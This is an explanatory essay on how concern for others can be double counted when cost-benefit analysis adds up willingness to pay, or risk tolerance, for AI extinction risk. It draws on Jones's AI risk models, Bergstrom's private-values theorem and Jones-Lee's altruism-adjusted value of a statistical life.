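# Double counting of concern for others when adding up people's tolerance of AI catastrophe risk

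## What is added up, and where concern for others enters

Cost-benefit analysis is a way of judging a public decision by adding up what it is worth, in money, to each person it affects and comparing the total with the cost. Governments use the method for air pollution and road safety, and economists have begun to apply it to the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction. Double counting can arise because people care whether others live. If a woman's answer to "what would you pay to avoid this risk?" includes something for her sister's life, and the sister answers the same question, the sister's life enters the total twice. An analyst could remove concern for others from every answer, but the total would then omit something the woman would pay for, and it might omit future people altogether, since nobody can ask them.

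### The quantities

Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up to avoid a risk. Someone who would give up at most $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year has a willingness to pay of $1,000 for that reduction. Willingness to accept is the least a person would take to bear a risk. The same person might ask for $1,100 to take on an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. *Analyzing Benefits* (2024), a chapter of the US Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines for its economists, uses "willingness to pay" for both. In theory, this does little harm when the risk is tiny. It matters when the risk is large, because nobody can pay more than they own, while there may be no sum for which a person would accept a high chance of death.

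The value of a statistical life (VSL) is willingness to pay for a small cut in one's own risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. Here that is $1,000 divided by 1/10,000, or $10 million. The name misleads a little. Nobody has offered $10 million to go on living. Ten thousand people have each offered $1,000, and with the cut in place one fewer of them, on average, will die. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2024) put the central figure at $10.7 million in 2022 dollars, the mean of a distribution that the agency fitted to 26 estimates running from $1.34 million to $30.23 million. (The agency does not apply the figure everywhere. According to Milford (2026), in *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations*, it has stopped putting money values on the health benefits of cutting ozone and fine particles, and simply lists some of the health effects.)

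Twenty-one of the 26 estimates come from labour markets, where economists infer from wages how much extra pay workers require for extra danger. That extra pay compensates workers for their own risk. So most of the evidence behind the VSL concerns private value, which is what a change is worth to a person counting only its effects on that person. It includes little altruistic value, which is what a change is worth to a person because of its effects on others. Altruistic value enters when a survey asks people about a programme that protects everybody.

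Risk tolerance is the highest probability of catastrophe a person would accept in return for the gains AI is expected to bring. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) calculated this limit for a model economy in which AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. The limit depends heavily on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If it falls slowly, the model's planner accepts a risk of up to 35%; with two faster rates of decline, the limit drops to 4.9% and 1.9%. If AI also halves ordinary mortality, the three limits rise to about 57%, 29% and 27%. Tolerance will also differ between people, since poor people gain more from extra consumption and so have more reason to accept the risk. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford policy institute SIEPR, Jones adds that the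 entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

The usual way to combine people's risk tolerances is to convert them into money, because the probabilities themselves cannot be added: if one person would accept a 5% risk and another 2%, society's tolerance is not 7%. Suppose a person expects gains worth $500,000 from AI and has a VSL of $10 million, so each percentage point of risk costs them $100,000. If that price stays constant (a rough assumption once risks reach several percent), the person's tolerance is 5%. A neighbour with the same VSL who expects only $200,000 has a tolerance of 2%. Together they expect $700,000 and lose $200,000 per percentage point, so their joint limit is 3.5%. At that level the first person is $150,000 ahead and the neighbour $150,000 behind, so a transfer of the first person's entire net gain would just compensate the neighbour.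 Below 3.5%, the two have a net gain to share. Economists call such a change a potential Pareto improvement, meaning that its costs could be shared so that someone is better off and nobody is worse off. This is the justification for adding, and it is exact for entirely selfish people. Bergstrom (2004), in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, proves that a public project is a potential Pareto improvement for such people if and only if their summed willingness to pay exceeds its cost.

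### Jones's sum for AI risk

Jones (2025) gives the best-known figure of this kind for AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* Jones multiplies the roughly $10 million at which US policymakers value a life by an assumed 1% chance that AI kills everyone, which gives $100,000 per person. That is more than a year's output per head in the United States, about $85,000, but the risk is to the rest of a person's life, perhaps forty years. If the danger falls within the next ten to twenty years, Jones estimates that spending 5–10% of income a year could be appropriate, before accounting for whether the spending would work.

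To make that allowance, Jones derives a condition for the best level of spending:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, δ is the risk, V is the value of a person's remaining life as a multiple of one year's consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones puts η at 0.01 as a cautious lower bound, δ at 1% and V at 180, which is $10 million divided by annual consumption of about $56,000. The product is 1.8%, so spending around 1.8% of national income could be justified. The full model gives 15.8% in the baseline case and an average of 8.1% over ten million runs with varied assumptions, though the best amount is zero in a third of the runs.

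None of these results includes any value for future generations. Jones calls the baseline "entirely selfish" and gives future generations zero weight, except in a variant.

The calculation is also not literally a sum over people. Jones models a representative agent, a single decision-maker who stands in for everybody and divides income between consumption and safety. Multiplying $100,000 by about 340 million Americans gives $34 trillion, which can be read as the total the population would pay, but that interpretation is only consistent with the model, not part of it. In the paper, an agent pays for the agent's own survival, while in an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones asks what society would pay to spare one person a 1% chance of dying. The two amounts are the same if people are identical and selfish, but may differ if people vary or care about one another.

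*Existential AI risk* (Chevalier 2025), a published discussion of Jones's paper, points to a further assumption, that the loss of all human life equals the sum of the losses of each life. Actual spending gives this assumption little support. Chevalier estimates that US spending on deflecting asteroids implies a value of around $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method implies over the same ten-year horizon. The estimate is rough, and the gap may reflect the public's trouble with tiny probabilities as much as any real indifference to extinction. Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* acknowledges that the assumption may instead understate the loss. Its model treats the certain death of 10% of the population and a 10% chance of extinction as equally bad, because each person faces a 10% chance of dying either way, but many people feel that the two are not equal.

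### A respondent with a sister

A respondent may also care about other people. In this example, a survey asks a woman what she would pay for a programme that removes a 1% risk of extinction from AI. She would pay $100,000 for her own survival, as in Jones's sum, and another $20,000 because the programme also protects her sister. She would pay only a hundredth of a cent to protect any one stranger, but the country has 340 million of them, so this adds $34,000. She would pay a further $16,000 so that humanity does not end with the people now living. These amounts are invented to illustrate where each one is counted again.

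| What she is paying for | Her amount | Who states a private value for it |
|---|---|---|
| Her own survival | $100,000 | She does |
| Her sister's survival | $20,000 | The sister: $100,000 |
| The survival of 340 million strangers | $34,000 | Each stranger: $100,000 |
| Humanity's continuing | $16,000 | Nobody: the people concerned do not exist yet |
| Total | $170,000 | |

She answers $170,000. If everyone in the country answers as she does, the national total rises from $34 trillion to $57.8 trillion. Of the extra $23.8 trillion, about $18.4 trillion is for the survival of people who have already given a figure for themselves. The sister's $100,000, for example, was in the total before her family's concern for her was counted. Adding other people's affection raises the value of an average living person from $10 million to $15.4 million, even though nobody's own risk or dislike of risk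 has changed.

Real surveys have produced larger increases than this. In *Altruistic and private valuations of risk reduction*, Viscusi, Magat and Forrest (1987) asked 785 consumers what they would pay to reduce insecticide injuries in their own household and, separately, among other people. Bergstrom reports that the respondents, from Greensboro, North Carolina, would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for the whole state as for themselves alone, and about six times as much to reduce it for the whole country. These payments were hypothetical, and Andersson and Lindberg observe in *Benevolence and the value of road safety* that in most studies people offer less for a public safety measure than for a private one. Asking about everyone's safety therefore doesn't always produce a higher answer, but when the answer is five times higher, the treatment of concern for others can determine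 the result of the calculation.

### The case for each treatment

The woman's $20,000 reflects a real preference, since she would go without a car to make her sister safer. Economists do not normally ask why people want what they want. A bicycle that someone buys for a nephew counts toward demand for bicycles just as much as one the buyer means to ride. Leaving out the $20,000 would treat some of her wishes as the wrong sort. Bergstrom reports that the economist Michael Hanemann took this view, holding that a valuation with an altruistic motive is as legitimate as any other.

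Suppose two people face the same risk and each values her own life at $100,000. One has five relatives who would each pay $20,000 for her safety, and the other is a recluse. In a total that includes concern for others, the first person's life counts for $200,000 and the recluse's for $100,000. Few people would defend a policy that gives one person's safety twice the weight of another's because more people care about her. Double counting, in the sense that matters here, means giving one person's gain or loss extra weight because others care about it, without a reason for that extra weight. The economist Paul Milgrom concluded, against Hanemann, that only private values belong in the sum.

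Bergstrom illustrates the disagreement with an example that involves no deaths. Alice and Bob share a flat but keep separate budgets, and they can rent a larger one with a study for her and a lounge for him. Each would pay $100 a month for the room they would use and $50 a month for the other person to enjoy theirs. The extra rent is $250 a month. The benefits total $300 with the $50 amounts included, so they should move, but only $200 without them, so they should stay.

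### Three kinds of concern

Hanemann and Milgrom cannot both be right about the same $50, but the right way to treat it depends on the kind of concern people have for one another.

Pure altruism is concern for others' welfare as they themselves judge it, including their costs as well as their gains. Bergstrom writes the satisfaction of a purely altruistic person i as U<sub>i</sub>(v<sub>1</sub>, …, v<sub>n</sub>), where each v is one person's private satisfaction from their own consumption and from public goods. A purely altruistic woman therefore cares about what her sister gains or loses only as far as it changes the sister's own v. If a programme gives the sister safety she values at $100,000 and sends her a tax bill for $130,000, the woman regards her as $30,000 worse off. Bergstrom shows that when people care in this way, the values to add up are their private ones.

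Safety-focused altruism is concern for others' survival but not for their income or other sources of welfare. A woman with this kind of concern values her sister's safety but gives no weight to what her sister pays for it. Michael Jones-Lee, an economist who worked on the value of road safety, showed that the right figure in this case lies between the private value and the full stated value, so the sum should include some of the concern.

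The two kinds of concern also affect risk tolerance differently. Suppose the woman expects $500,000 from AI, leaving aside humanity's continuing for now. Counting only herself, she would accept a 5% risk. If her concern for her sister and the strangers is safety-focused, each percentage point of risk costs her $154,000 while her gains stay at $500,000, so her tolerance falls to about 3.2%. If she is purely altruistic and everyone else expects the same $500,000, she must give their gains the same weight as their risks. Her total gains and losses then grow in proportion, and her tolerance returns to 5%. A survey that recorded only her payment for the safety programme could not distinguish these two cases, though her tolerance of AI risk differs between them by almost two percentage points.

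The $16,000 the woman would pay for humanity to continue does not duplicate anyone's private value, because people not yet born have no entry of their own in the sum. If an analyst deletes it along with the rest of her concern for others, those future people are valued at zero. That does not mean 340 million payments of $16,000 measure what future lives are worth. The payments reflect how much living people care, so the total would double if the present population doubled, even if the number of future people stayed the same.

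## Why private values suffice when people care about each other's overall welfare

Alice and Bob still have to decide whether to pay $250 a month more for the larger flat. Bergstrom supposes that they split the extra rent equally. Alice would then pay $125 for a study worth $100 to her, so on her own account she would lose $25 a month. Bob would also lose $25, because he would pay $125 for a lounge worth $100 to him. Since Alice cares how Bob is doing, his loss gives her a second reason to turn the flat down.

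The arithmetic is short. Let v stand for a person's private satisfaction, which here is the money they have left for other things, plus $100 if they have their room. Each gives the other's satisfaction half the weight of their own, so Alice's overall satisfaction is v<sub>A</sub> + ½v<sub>B</sub> and Bob's is v<sub>B</sub> + ½v<sub>A</sub>. If the extra rent is p, each v changes by 100 − p/2, and each person's overall satisfaction changes by

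(100 − p/2) + ½(100 − p/2) = 150 − 0.75p

This is zero at a rent of $200 and −37.5 at $250. (The appendix to Bergstrom's 2004 draft has 3p/2 in place of 0.75p, and a break-even rent of $100. That is a slip; the main text has the correct $200.)

The break-even rent is the sum of the two people's private values, no matter how much they care about each other. If each gave the other full weight instead of half, every gain and loss would be larger, but the break-even rent would still be $200. However they split a rent of $250, their private changes add up to −$50 and their overall changes to −$75, so at least one of them must be worse off.

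The $300 total, which includes their concern for each other, comes from asking each of them separately what they would pay for the flat. Alice would truthfully answer $150 if she assumed that Bob paid nothing, because she would lose $50 herself but Bob's getting the lounge for free would be worth $50 to her. Bob would truthfully answer $150 if he assumed that Alice paid nothing. Since each answer assumes that the other person pays nothing, the two cannot both hold, and a rent of $300 would leave both people worse off.

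Johansson and Kriström (2021), in *On Misrepresentation of Altruistic Preferences in Discrete-Choice Experiments*, describe the same contradiction in general terms. A pure altruist has a reason to pay more than her private value only if she thinks others will pay less than theirs and so be better off. An analyst who then adds in the others' full private values contradicts the assumption behind her answer. If everybody pays exactly what the project is worth to them privately, nobody's private satisfaction changes, so the altruist has nothing to gain or lose on anyone else's behalf and pays only her private value. Johansson and Kriström show that this holds for any number of people and for changes of any size, including changes in people's chances of survival, even when income taxes distort behaviour.

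Sympathy can also lower the amount a person is willing to pay. In one numerical example, an altruist and a friend each have an income of 20,000, and both must pay the same amount for an environmental improvement that is privately worth 198 to the altruist. If the improvement is worth 394 to the friend, the altruist will agree to anything up to 264, because the friend would pay less than it is worth to them. If the friend cares more about money, and the improvement is worth only about 132 to them, the altruist's limit is 159. That is less than the improvement is worth to the altruist alone, because the friend would pay more than it is worth to them.

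### From one flat to a whole society

Bergstrom had already made this argument about public safety in *When is a Man's Life Worth More Than His Human Capital?* (1982). If Peter's benefits from a safety programme include what he would pay for Paul's safety, his costs must also include what Bergstrom calls "Peter's regrets for Paul's reduced consumption" (quoted in Brady, *The Value of Human Life*, 2008). Brady rejects the conclusion, arguing that people care more about others' safety than about others' incomes. That objection challenges the assumption of pure altruism but not the reasoning based on it.

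According to the Newcastle University thesis *The Value of Public Goods in Altruistic Societies*, Bergstrom found in 1982 that the best level of safety spending is the same for a society of pure altruists as for a society of selfish people. Jones-Lee called this "rather arresting". The reason is that pure altruists would all welcome any rearrangement that raised everyone's private satisfaction, so a society that could still make one is not at its best. If pure altruists cannot improve on a state, selfish people could not improve on it either, so it meets the same conditions for the best level of spending.

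Someone judging a policy needs a different result, because societies are rarely at an optimum and the question is usually whether one particular change is worth making. Bergstrom's 2006 paper in the *American Economic Review* addresses this question. In its model, each person i has private consumption x<sub>i</sub>, and everyone shares the public goods y, which could include a level of safety from AI. Private satisfaction is v<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>, y). Overall satisfaction, U<sub>i</sub>, rises with the person's own v and never falls when somebody else's v rises. Society has a fixed total W to divide between private consumption and the cost of the public goods, C(y).

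A person's private value for a change from y to y′ is the payment w<sub>i</sub> that would leave their private satisfaction where it was:

v<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>i</sub> − w<sub>i</sub>, y′) = v<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>, y)

A project passes the private-values test if these amounts add up to more than its extra cost, C(y′) − C(y).

If a change passes the test, it is a potential Pareto improvement. Since the private values add up to more than the cost, each person can pay slightly less than their own w<sub>i</sub> and the total will still cover the cost. Everyone's private satisfaction then rises, and so does their overall satisfaction. If the extra rent for the flat were $180, Alice and Bob could pay $90 each and gain $10 each privately, or $15 each including their affection for each other. The proof holds even if the change is large or people care about each other unequally.

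However, a project can fail the private-values test and still make everyone better off. Suppose a woman has an income of $100,000 a year and her brother has $10,000. For both of them, private satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, so an extra dollar does him ten times as much good as it does her. She gives his satisfaction half the weight of her own, and he cares only about himself. A public project costs $1,000 and is worth $600 to him and nothing to her, so it fails the private-values test by $400. Yet if she pays the whole bill, both of them are better off, because half of his gain in satisfaction is about three times the satisfaction she loses by giving up $1,000.

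She would do even better to give him the $1,000 in cash. Bergstrom points out that when everyone would welcome a redistribution that has not happened, even a small and entirely wasteful project can count as a potential Pareto improvement, because the redistribution can accompany it. To exclude such cases, he considers starting points that are "distributionally efficient", meaning that no redistribution of private goods could make someone better off without making anyone else worse off.

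Even from such a starting point, a large project can fail the private-values test and still benefit everyone. Flores (2002), in *Non-paternalistic altruism and welfare economics*, traced the error to cases where a public good affects which distribution of income people prefer. Suppose the sister has already given her brother as much as she wants to, so another dollar for him is worth exactly a dollar to her. He has $10,000 a year and is disabled, and his satisfaction is 2√(xy), where x is his income in tens of thousands of dollars and y is the quality of local transport. A better service would raise y from 1 to 1.44 at a cost of $4,000. He would pay at most $3,056 for it and she has no use for it, so it fails the test. But the service would also make his money more useful to him. If she paid for it and gave him another $4,400, his satisfaction would rise from 2 to 2.88, which is worth $8,800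 to her, and she would spend $8,400.

Flores found that this error cannot occur when private satisfaction is transferable between people, as it is for Alice and Bob, who value a dollar the same with or without the extra rooms.

Private values still give the right direction for small changes. The test, which goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson, is to add up what each person would privately pay, per unit, for a little more of a public good and compare the total with the cost of providing it. Bergstrom proves that if the total falls short of the cost, and the starting point is distributionally efficient, then no increase in that public good, large or small, can be a potential Pareto improvement. If the total exceeds the cost, the same is true of any decrease. In the transport example, the brother would pay for the first small improvements at a rate of $10,000 per unit of y, while the service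 costs about $9,100 per unit. A modest improvement would therefore have passed a test based on private values alone, but the test was wrong about how large the improvement should be.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose people's private values for a little more AI safety add up to less than it costs. Cutting safety spending slightly and sharing out the savings would then make everyone privately better off, and so better off overall. Suppose also that some increase in safety spending could make everyone better off. An average of the two plans, weighted so that the cut and the increase cancel out, leaves safety spending unchanged and only redistributes money. If this average is affordable and people like it at least as well as the plans it combines, everyone would welcome it. But by assumption no redistribution makes everyone better off, so no increase in safety spending can do so either.

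Bergstrom's technical assumptions are needed for the averaging step. The cost per unit of the public good must not fall as society buys more of it (C must be convex). Each v must be concave, which roughly means that extra money and public goods bring less and less additional satisfaction. Each U must be quasi-concave, so that people do not prefer extreme distributions of welfare to a mixture of them. The proof that passing the private-values test is sufficient does not require any of these assumptions.

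### Growth and cures that other people forgo

When a government slows AI development to make it safer, people lose benefits they would have had by not waiting, such as higher incomes and earlier cures. A pure altruist who counts preventing other people's deaths among the slowdown's benefits must also count those people's lost growth and delayed cures among its harms.

The woman in the survey example, again leaving aside any value she places on humanity's continuing, would pay $100,000 to remove a 1% extinction risk to herself and $54,000 to remove it for her sister and the strangers. Suppose a slowdown would remove the risk but cost each person $130,000 in income and health. If she considered only herself, she would oppose it, because she would lose $30,000 overall. A survey about the safety benefits would record $154,000, which is more than her own share of the cost, and would count her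 as a supporter. But her payments imply that she gives these other people's welfare, taken together, 0.54 of the weight of her own, so their losses from the slowdown add $70,200 to the cost as she values it. Her benefits are then $154,000 and her costs $200,200, a net loss of $46,200, so she opposes the slowdown more strongly than a selfish person would.

An analyst might make the opposite mistake, which favours AI, by counting her pleasure at other people's cures and higher incomes but only her own risk of death. If she expects AI to bring everyone gains worth $500,000 each, her gains would come to $770,000. Each percentage point of risk would cost her $100,000, so she would seem to accept a risk of 7.7% instead of 5%.

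It is especially easy to count cures as gains in income rather than survival. In Jones's model, the acceptable risks rise steeply if AI also halves ordinary mortality, so lives saved can make up much of the case for going ahead. Someone who cared only about other people's survival, and not their incomes, would still have to count those lives.

Pure altruism can change individual risk tolerances without changing the joint limit. Of the two neighbours discussed earlier, Nora expected $500,000 from AI and had a selfish tolerance of 5%, while Otto expected $200,000 and had a selfish tolerance of 2%. If each gives the other's welfare half as much weight as their own, Nora's tolerance falls to 4% because she minds Otto's losses, and Otto's rises to 3% because he is glad of Nora's gains. Their joint limit stays at 3.5%. A survey of purely altruistic people might therefore find more agreement than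 a survey of selfish ones, even though society as a whole would have no more reason to accept or refuse the risk.

### How well the assumptions fit AI

Bergstrom's model was not designed for extinction risk, and several of its assumptions are doubtful there. But the proof that passing is sufficient works for a change of any size, provided that each w<sub>i</sub> is what the person would pay for the whole change. At large risks, that amount may be very different from the risk multiplied by the VSL.

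The Samuelson condition is less robust because its proof averages two plans, which makes sense only if the plans in between exist. A government can spend half as much on safety research, but there may be no halfway point between deploying a dangerous system and not deploying it. The usual formula for valuing risks to life also violates one of Bergstrom's assumptions. It multiplies a person's chance of survival by their satisfaction if they survive, and this product is not concave because money is worth more to someone who is more likely to live to spend it. This violation does not matter if everyone faces the same extinction risk and people add up their own and others' satisfaction with fixed positive weights, because they then still prefer averages in the way the proof requires. That preference is not guaranteed when people face different risks.

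Large changes also bring back the problem that Flores identified. AI could greatly alter what money can do for people, for instance by creating treatments that only some could afford. Gifts that nobody wants to make today might then become worthwhile, and the private-values test could be too strict, rejecting an AI programme that would leave everyone better off once those gifts were made.

Another difficulty with large changes arises even when people are selfish, so leaving out altruistic values does not prevent it. The economist Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that a change and its later reversal can both pass a compensation test. *The Value of Public Goods in Altruistic Societies* describes this paradox as a general weakness of such tests. AI could produce an example if a population accepted a continuing risk in exchange for rapid growth, became rich, put a much higher money value on its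 lives as a result, and then found that giving up the technology passed the same test.

#### Transfers between countries

In the model, society can divide its total resources in any way it likes. This is unrealistic within a country and much more so between countries. Suppose Nora lives in a country that is building advanced AI and Otto lives in one that is not. At their joint limit, compensating Otto would take Nora's entire net gain of $150,000, and governments do not make transfers on that scale. If both people are selfish and Otto is not compensated, any risk above 2% harms him, even when the sum of private values is still positive.

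Concern for others now affects the answer. If Nora and Otto give each other half weight, both are willing to accept a risk of up to 3% with no transfer, because at 3% half of Nora's $200,000 net gain makes up for Otto's $100,000 loss. Half weight is a lot to expect between strangers in different countries, though. If each gives the other a hundredth of the weight they give themselves, Otto's limit is only about 2.03%.

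So when transfers are limited, the worldwide sum of private values is too favourable to whatever policy is under review, whether that is a slowdown or a race to build. For example, people in rich countries might be willing to pay so much for safety that a worldwide slowdown would pass the test, even though people in poor countries would lose growth without compensation. An analyst can partly correct for this by applying the test separately to each group within which compensation is realistic. Bergstrom recommends treating cost-benefit analysis as a first step, followed by a study of who would win and lose under the proposed way of paying. He quotes John Hicks, one of the economists who introduced the compensation test, on the "roll of victims" that economic progress has accumulated through reforms that went ahead without compensation.

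Because transfers are limited, the world is also unlikely to be distributionally efficient. The woman in the survey example gives each stranger a billionth of the weight she gives herself, so she would never give one of them a dollar. But if all 340 million people in the country feel as she does, their concern for that stranger adds up to 0.34 of the weight each gives herself. If a dollar does the stranger at least four times as much good as it does the average taxpayer, a gift funded by a tax on everybody would leave every taxpayer better off, even counting their concern for what the others pay. Many people are poor enough to benefit that much. The private-values test can therefore be too strict about projects that help them, such as a programme to supply AI-designed medicines to poor countries. Cash might help them more, but if cash transfers on that scale will not happen, the medicines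 may still leave everyone better off.

#### Compensation and extinction

If an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, people must be compensated for the risk either beforehand or afterwards, if the catastrophe has not happened. For small risks, paying only if people survive raises the required payment only slightly. Otto, who needs $150,000 to accept a 3.5% risk, would need about $155,400 if he received the money only in the 96.5% of cases where he survives (ignoring interest and any change in what money is worth to him).

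The larger problem is that his compensation is supposed to come from AI's gains, most of which may arrive only after he has borne the risk. Until then he has a promise from people or governments who may not keep it. Extinction also rules out compensating a person's family after his death. A miner who cares about his family may accept a dangerous job partly because they would be paid if he died, but extinction would kill them too. These problems reduce the compensation people can receive, so the sum of private values makes a risky AI programme look more acceptable than it is.

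Most people who lose from a slowdown are in a better position, because they will be alive later and can share in the growth when it comes. The exception is people who die of diseases that faster AI progress would have cured in time. They cannot be compensated later either, although their families could be. A comparison of the two policies should therefore consider how many people on each side could not be compensated, as well as the money totals.

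#### Who cares about whom

People care far more about their relatives than about strangers, and some people have many relatives while others have none. Private values still suffice despite these differences, as long as those who lose from a policy receive compensation. Bergstrom's proof allows each person to give each other person any weight of zero or more, because everyone would welcome a change that leaves everybody privately better off, whatever those weights are.

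Without compensation, uneven concern does matter. *Citizen Preferences and BCA*, by Beeson, Chilton and colleagues, studies a test that, unlike Bergstrom's, holds each person's share of the tax fixed and adds up everyone's overall satisfaction, including altruism. In one example, Alice, Bob and Chioma each give the other two a weight of 0.2, and a project costs £600 and brings £600 of benefits. Private values give the right answer under this test however the benefits and taxes are divided.

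The result changes if Bob and Chioma give that weight only to Alice, who is the poorest, and Alice gives no weight to either of them. Suppose each of the three pays £200 in tax, and the benefits are worth £100 to Alice, £200 to Bob and £300 to Chioma. Alice's private loss of £100 counts for £140, because Bob and Chioma also give it weight, while Chioma's gain of £100 counts for only £100. By the formula of Beeson and colleagues, total satisfaction falls by £40. If Alice and Chioma swap benefits, it rises by £40, though the private values still add up to £600. If each person's tax equals their own benefit, nobody gains or loses in either case, so who cares about whom doesn't affect the total.

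Judged by a measure that includes concern for others, the sum of private values is too favourable to an AI policy if the uncompensated losses fall mainly on people whom many others care about, such as children, and too unfavourable if they fall on people whom few others think about. Many would regard the second result as a fault in the measure.

The model also excludes hostility by assuming that no one's overall satisfaction falls when another person gains. This assumption does not fit competition over AI between rival states well. Suppose that joint development would bring a citizen of one country $10,000 and a citizen of its rival $30,000, at no cost to anyone, and that the first citizen gives the second's gains a weight of minus one half. The project passes the private-values test, but the first citizen counts herself $5,000 worse off. An analyst may still use only private values on the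 grounds that ill will should not influence public policy. That would be a moral judgement about which preferences to respect, and Bergstrom's proof does not support it because the proof takes people's concerns for one another as they are.

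## Concern only for other people's survival, and when to add it

Bergstrom's theorem applies to a woman who minds her sister's tax bill as much as she values her sister's safety. Many people's concern is less balanced. For example, someone may buy a smoke alarm for a brother but feel no urge to send him the same amount in cash. Brady quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow, who thought in 1963 that people wanted to improve others' health more than other aspects of their welfare. If Arrow was right, a sum of private values omits something people would pay for.

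*Altruism and the value of other people's safety* (Jones-Lee, 1991) shows that the value of a statistical life (VSL) should include the full amount people would pay for others' safety if and only if their altruism is exclusively safety-focused, which is the extreme case. The analysis is utilitarian, so the best policy is the one that produces the most total satisfaction, including the satisfaction people take in one another's safety.

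The "if" half is fairly intuitive. If the woman in the survey example is indifferent to what her sister and the strangers pay, nothing needs to be subtracted from the $54,000 she would give for their safety. Their safety is then a public good for her, like a flood barrier.

This half of the result does not depend on adding up satisfaction. Bergstrom's proof that summed willingness to pay is the right test for selfish people requires only that each person's satisfaction depends on their own money and a list of public goods. Other people's chances of survival can go on that list, so the proof also covers purely safety-focused people. Hanemann was therefore right about concern of this kind, and the sum should use the woman's $154,000 instead of her private $100,000.

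The "only if" half means that the full amount is too high if she minds even slightly what the others have to pay.

### A multiplier for mixed concern

Most people probably care about both the safety and the incomes of others, though not equally. *Paternalistic Altruism and the Value of Statistical Life* (Jones-Lee, 1992) extended the analysis to more degrees and types of concern. The main result is easy to derive if everyone is identical.

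Let V be the private VSL. Let S be a person's total concern for everyone else's safety, relative to concern for their own, and let H be the same for money. If a programme cuts everyone's risk of death by a small amount r, each person values the cut in their own risk at rV and the cuts in everyone else's risk at S × rV. If the programme costs everyone c dollars, each person loses c and minds the others' losses as much as losing a further H × c. The programme therefore makes everyone better off if

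(1 + S) × rV > (1 + H) × c

The programme's cost per death prevented is c/r. Rearranging the inequality shows that the programme is worth having if this cost is below

V × (1 + S) / (1 + H)

This is the VSL to use. Concern for others' safety raises it, and concern for their money lowers it.

Risk tolerance changes in the opposite direction. Suppose AI would bring each person $100,000 in extra income and the private VSL is $10 million, so a selfish person would accept a risk of up to 1%. People who care about others' money also value others' extra income, so the gains are multiplied by 1 + H and the risk by 1 + S, which makes the tolerance 1% × (1 + H)/(1 + S).

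| Kind of concern | S | H | VSL to use | Risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | $10 million | 1% |
| Only for others' safety | 1 | 0 | $20 million | 0.5% |
| Equal for safety and money | 1 | 1 | $10 million | 1% |
| More for money than for safety | 0.5 | 1 | $7.5 million | 1.33% |

In the last row, people who care about one another have a lower VSL than selfish people. This can happen if they badly want others to escape poverty but regard the risks people run as largely each person's own business. They would object to a safety tax on the poor more than selfish people would, and would be more willing to accept a risk from AI if it made the poor richer.

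*Estimating an Altruism Adjusted Measure of the Value of a Statistical Life* (Long, 2013) restates Jones-Lee's formula, which assumes that people care only about their families. The formula multiplies each person's private value by a fraction, then averages over the population. The numerator is 1 plus S, the person's total relative concern for the safety of the other family members. The denominator is 1 plus H, the same total for money. For identical people, this is the formula derived above. Long also derives a version in which anyone can care about anyone. For two identical people who give each other's safety a weight s and each other's money a weight h, it reduces to (1 + s)/(1 + h).

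The multiplier also explains why Jones-Lee's 1991 result seems to conflict with Bergstrom's summary of it. Both are correct, but they apply to different people. Bergstrom's summary, in which the right value lies between the private and the full one, applies to people who care about others' incomes but care more about their safety. If S is 1 and H is 0.5, for example, the multiplier is 1.33, between the private value of 1 and the full value of 2. Jones-Lee's result applies to people who care about others' safety but not about their incomes. H is then 0, and with S still at 1 the multiplier is the full 2.

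According to Brady, Jones-Lee estimated that allowing for altruism would raise the VSL by 10–40%. That would turn $10 million into $11–14 million, and a tolerance of 1% into 0.71–0.91%. If people cared as much about everyone else's safety combined as about their own (S = 1), this increase would imply an H of about 0.43 to 0.82. So the estimate fits people who care a good deal about others' money as well as their safety. Long's survey of Americans suggests a larger adjustment.

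Even a modest increase in estimated benefits to allow for altruism can decide whether a policy passes a cost-benefit test. Brady reexamined the EPA's 2006 standard for fine particles, whose costs exceeded its benefits by $20–100 million in the western states outside California. Raising the benefits by 2.5–15% would have reversed that result.

A small amount of concern for other people's money can be just as decisive. Suppose the slowdown that would remove a 1% extinction risk costs each person $130,000, all of it in lost income. If the woman's concern for others is only for their survival, her benefits of $154,000 exceed her cost by $24,000, and she supports the slowdown. If she also cares about everyone else's money, she supports it only if H is below about 0.18.

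#### When people differ

An analyst cannot always put the population's average S and H into the formula. Suppose half of all families have S = 1 and H = 0, and the other half have S = 0 and H = 1. The multiplier is 2 for the first half and 0.5 for the second, and Jones-Lee's formula averages these to get 1.25. Using the average S and H, which are both 0.5, would give a multiplier of 1 instead. To use Jones-Lee's formula, an analyst needs to know how the same people feel about both others' safety and others' money. Long reports that Jones-Lee knew of no such data.

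Long's more general formula can also give absurd answers. In one example, two people care about each other, yet the multiplier is −1.2, as if they would pay for somebody to die. With two people, the multiplier can be negative only if one would give up more than a dollar to give the other a dollar, and the other would not do the same. The formula assumes that the government has already set taxes so that taking a dollar from either person reduces total satisfaction by the same amount. No taxes can achieve that for this pair while their weights stay the same, because moving money to the favoured person always raises the total. A negative multiplier is therefore a sign that the formula does not apply.

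### Whether this concern deserves weight

Safety-focused altruism is paternalistic because it favours more safety for other people than they would choose to buy with their own money. Brady describes a 2007 experiment in which Fredric Jacobsson and colleagues offered 360 students a hypothetical choice between giving money and giving nicotine patches to a poor patient with diabetes. The students knew that the patient would rather have the money, but 90% chose the patches.

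But overriding other people's preferences doesn't by itself change the VSL. Andersson and Lindberg note that Jones-Lee extended Bergstrom's result to "pure paternalists", who care about both the safety and the wealth of others but ignore how those people would trade one for the other. If the woman wants everybody to make that trade as she would, and everyone has the same private VSL, her S and H are equal and the multiplier is 1. An adjustment is needed only if people's concern for others favours either safety or money.

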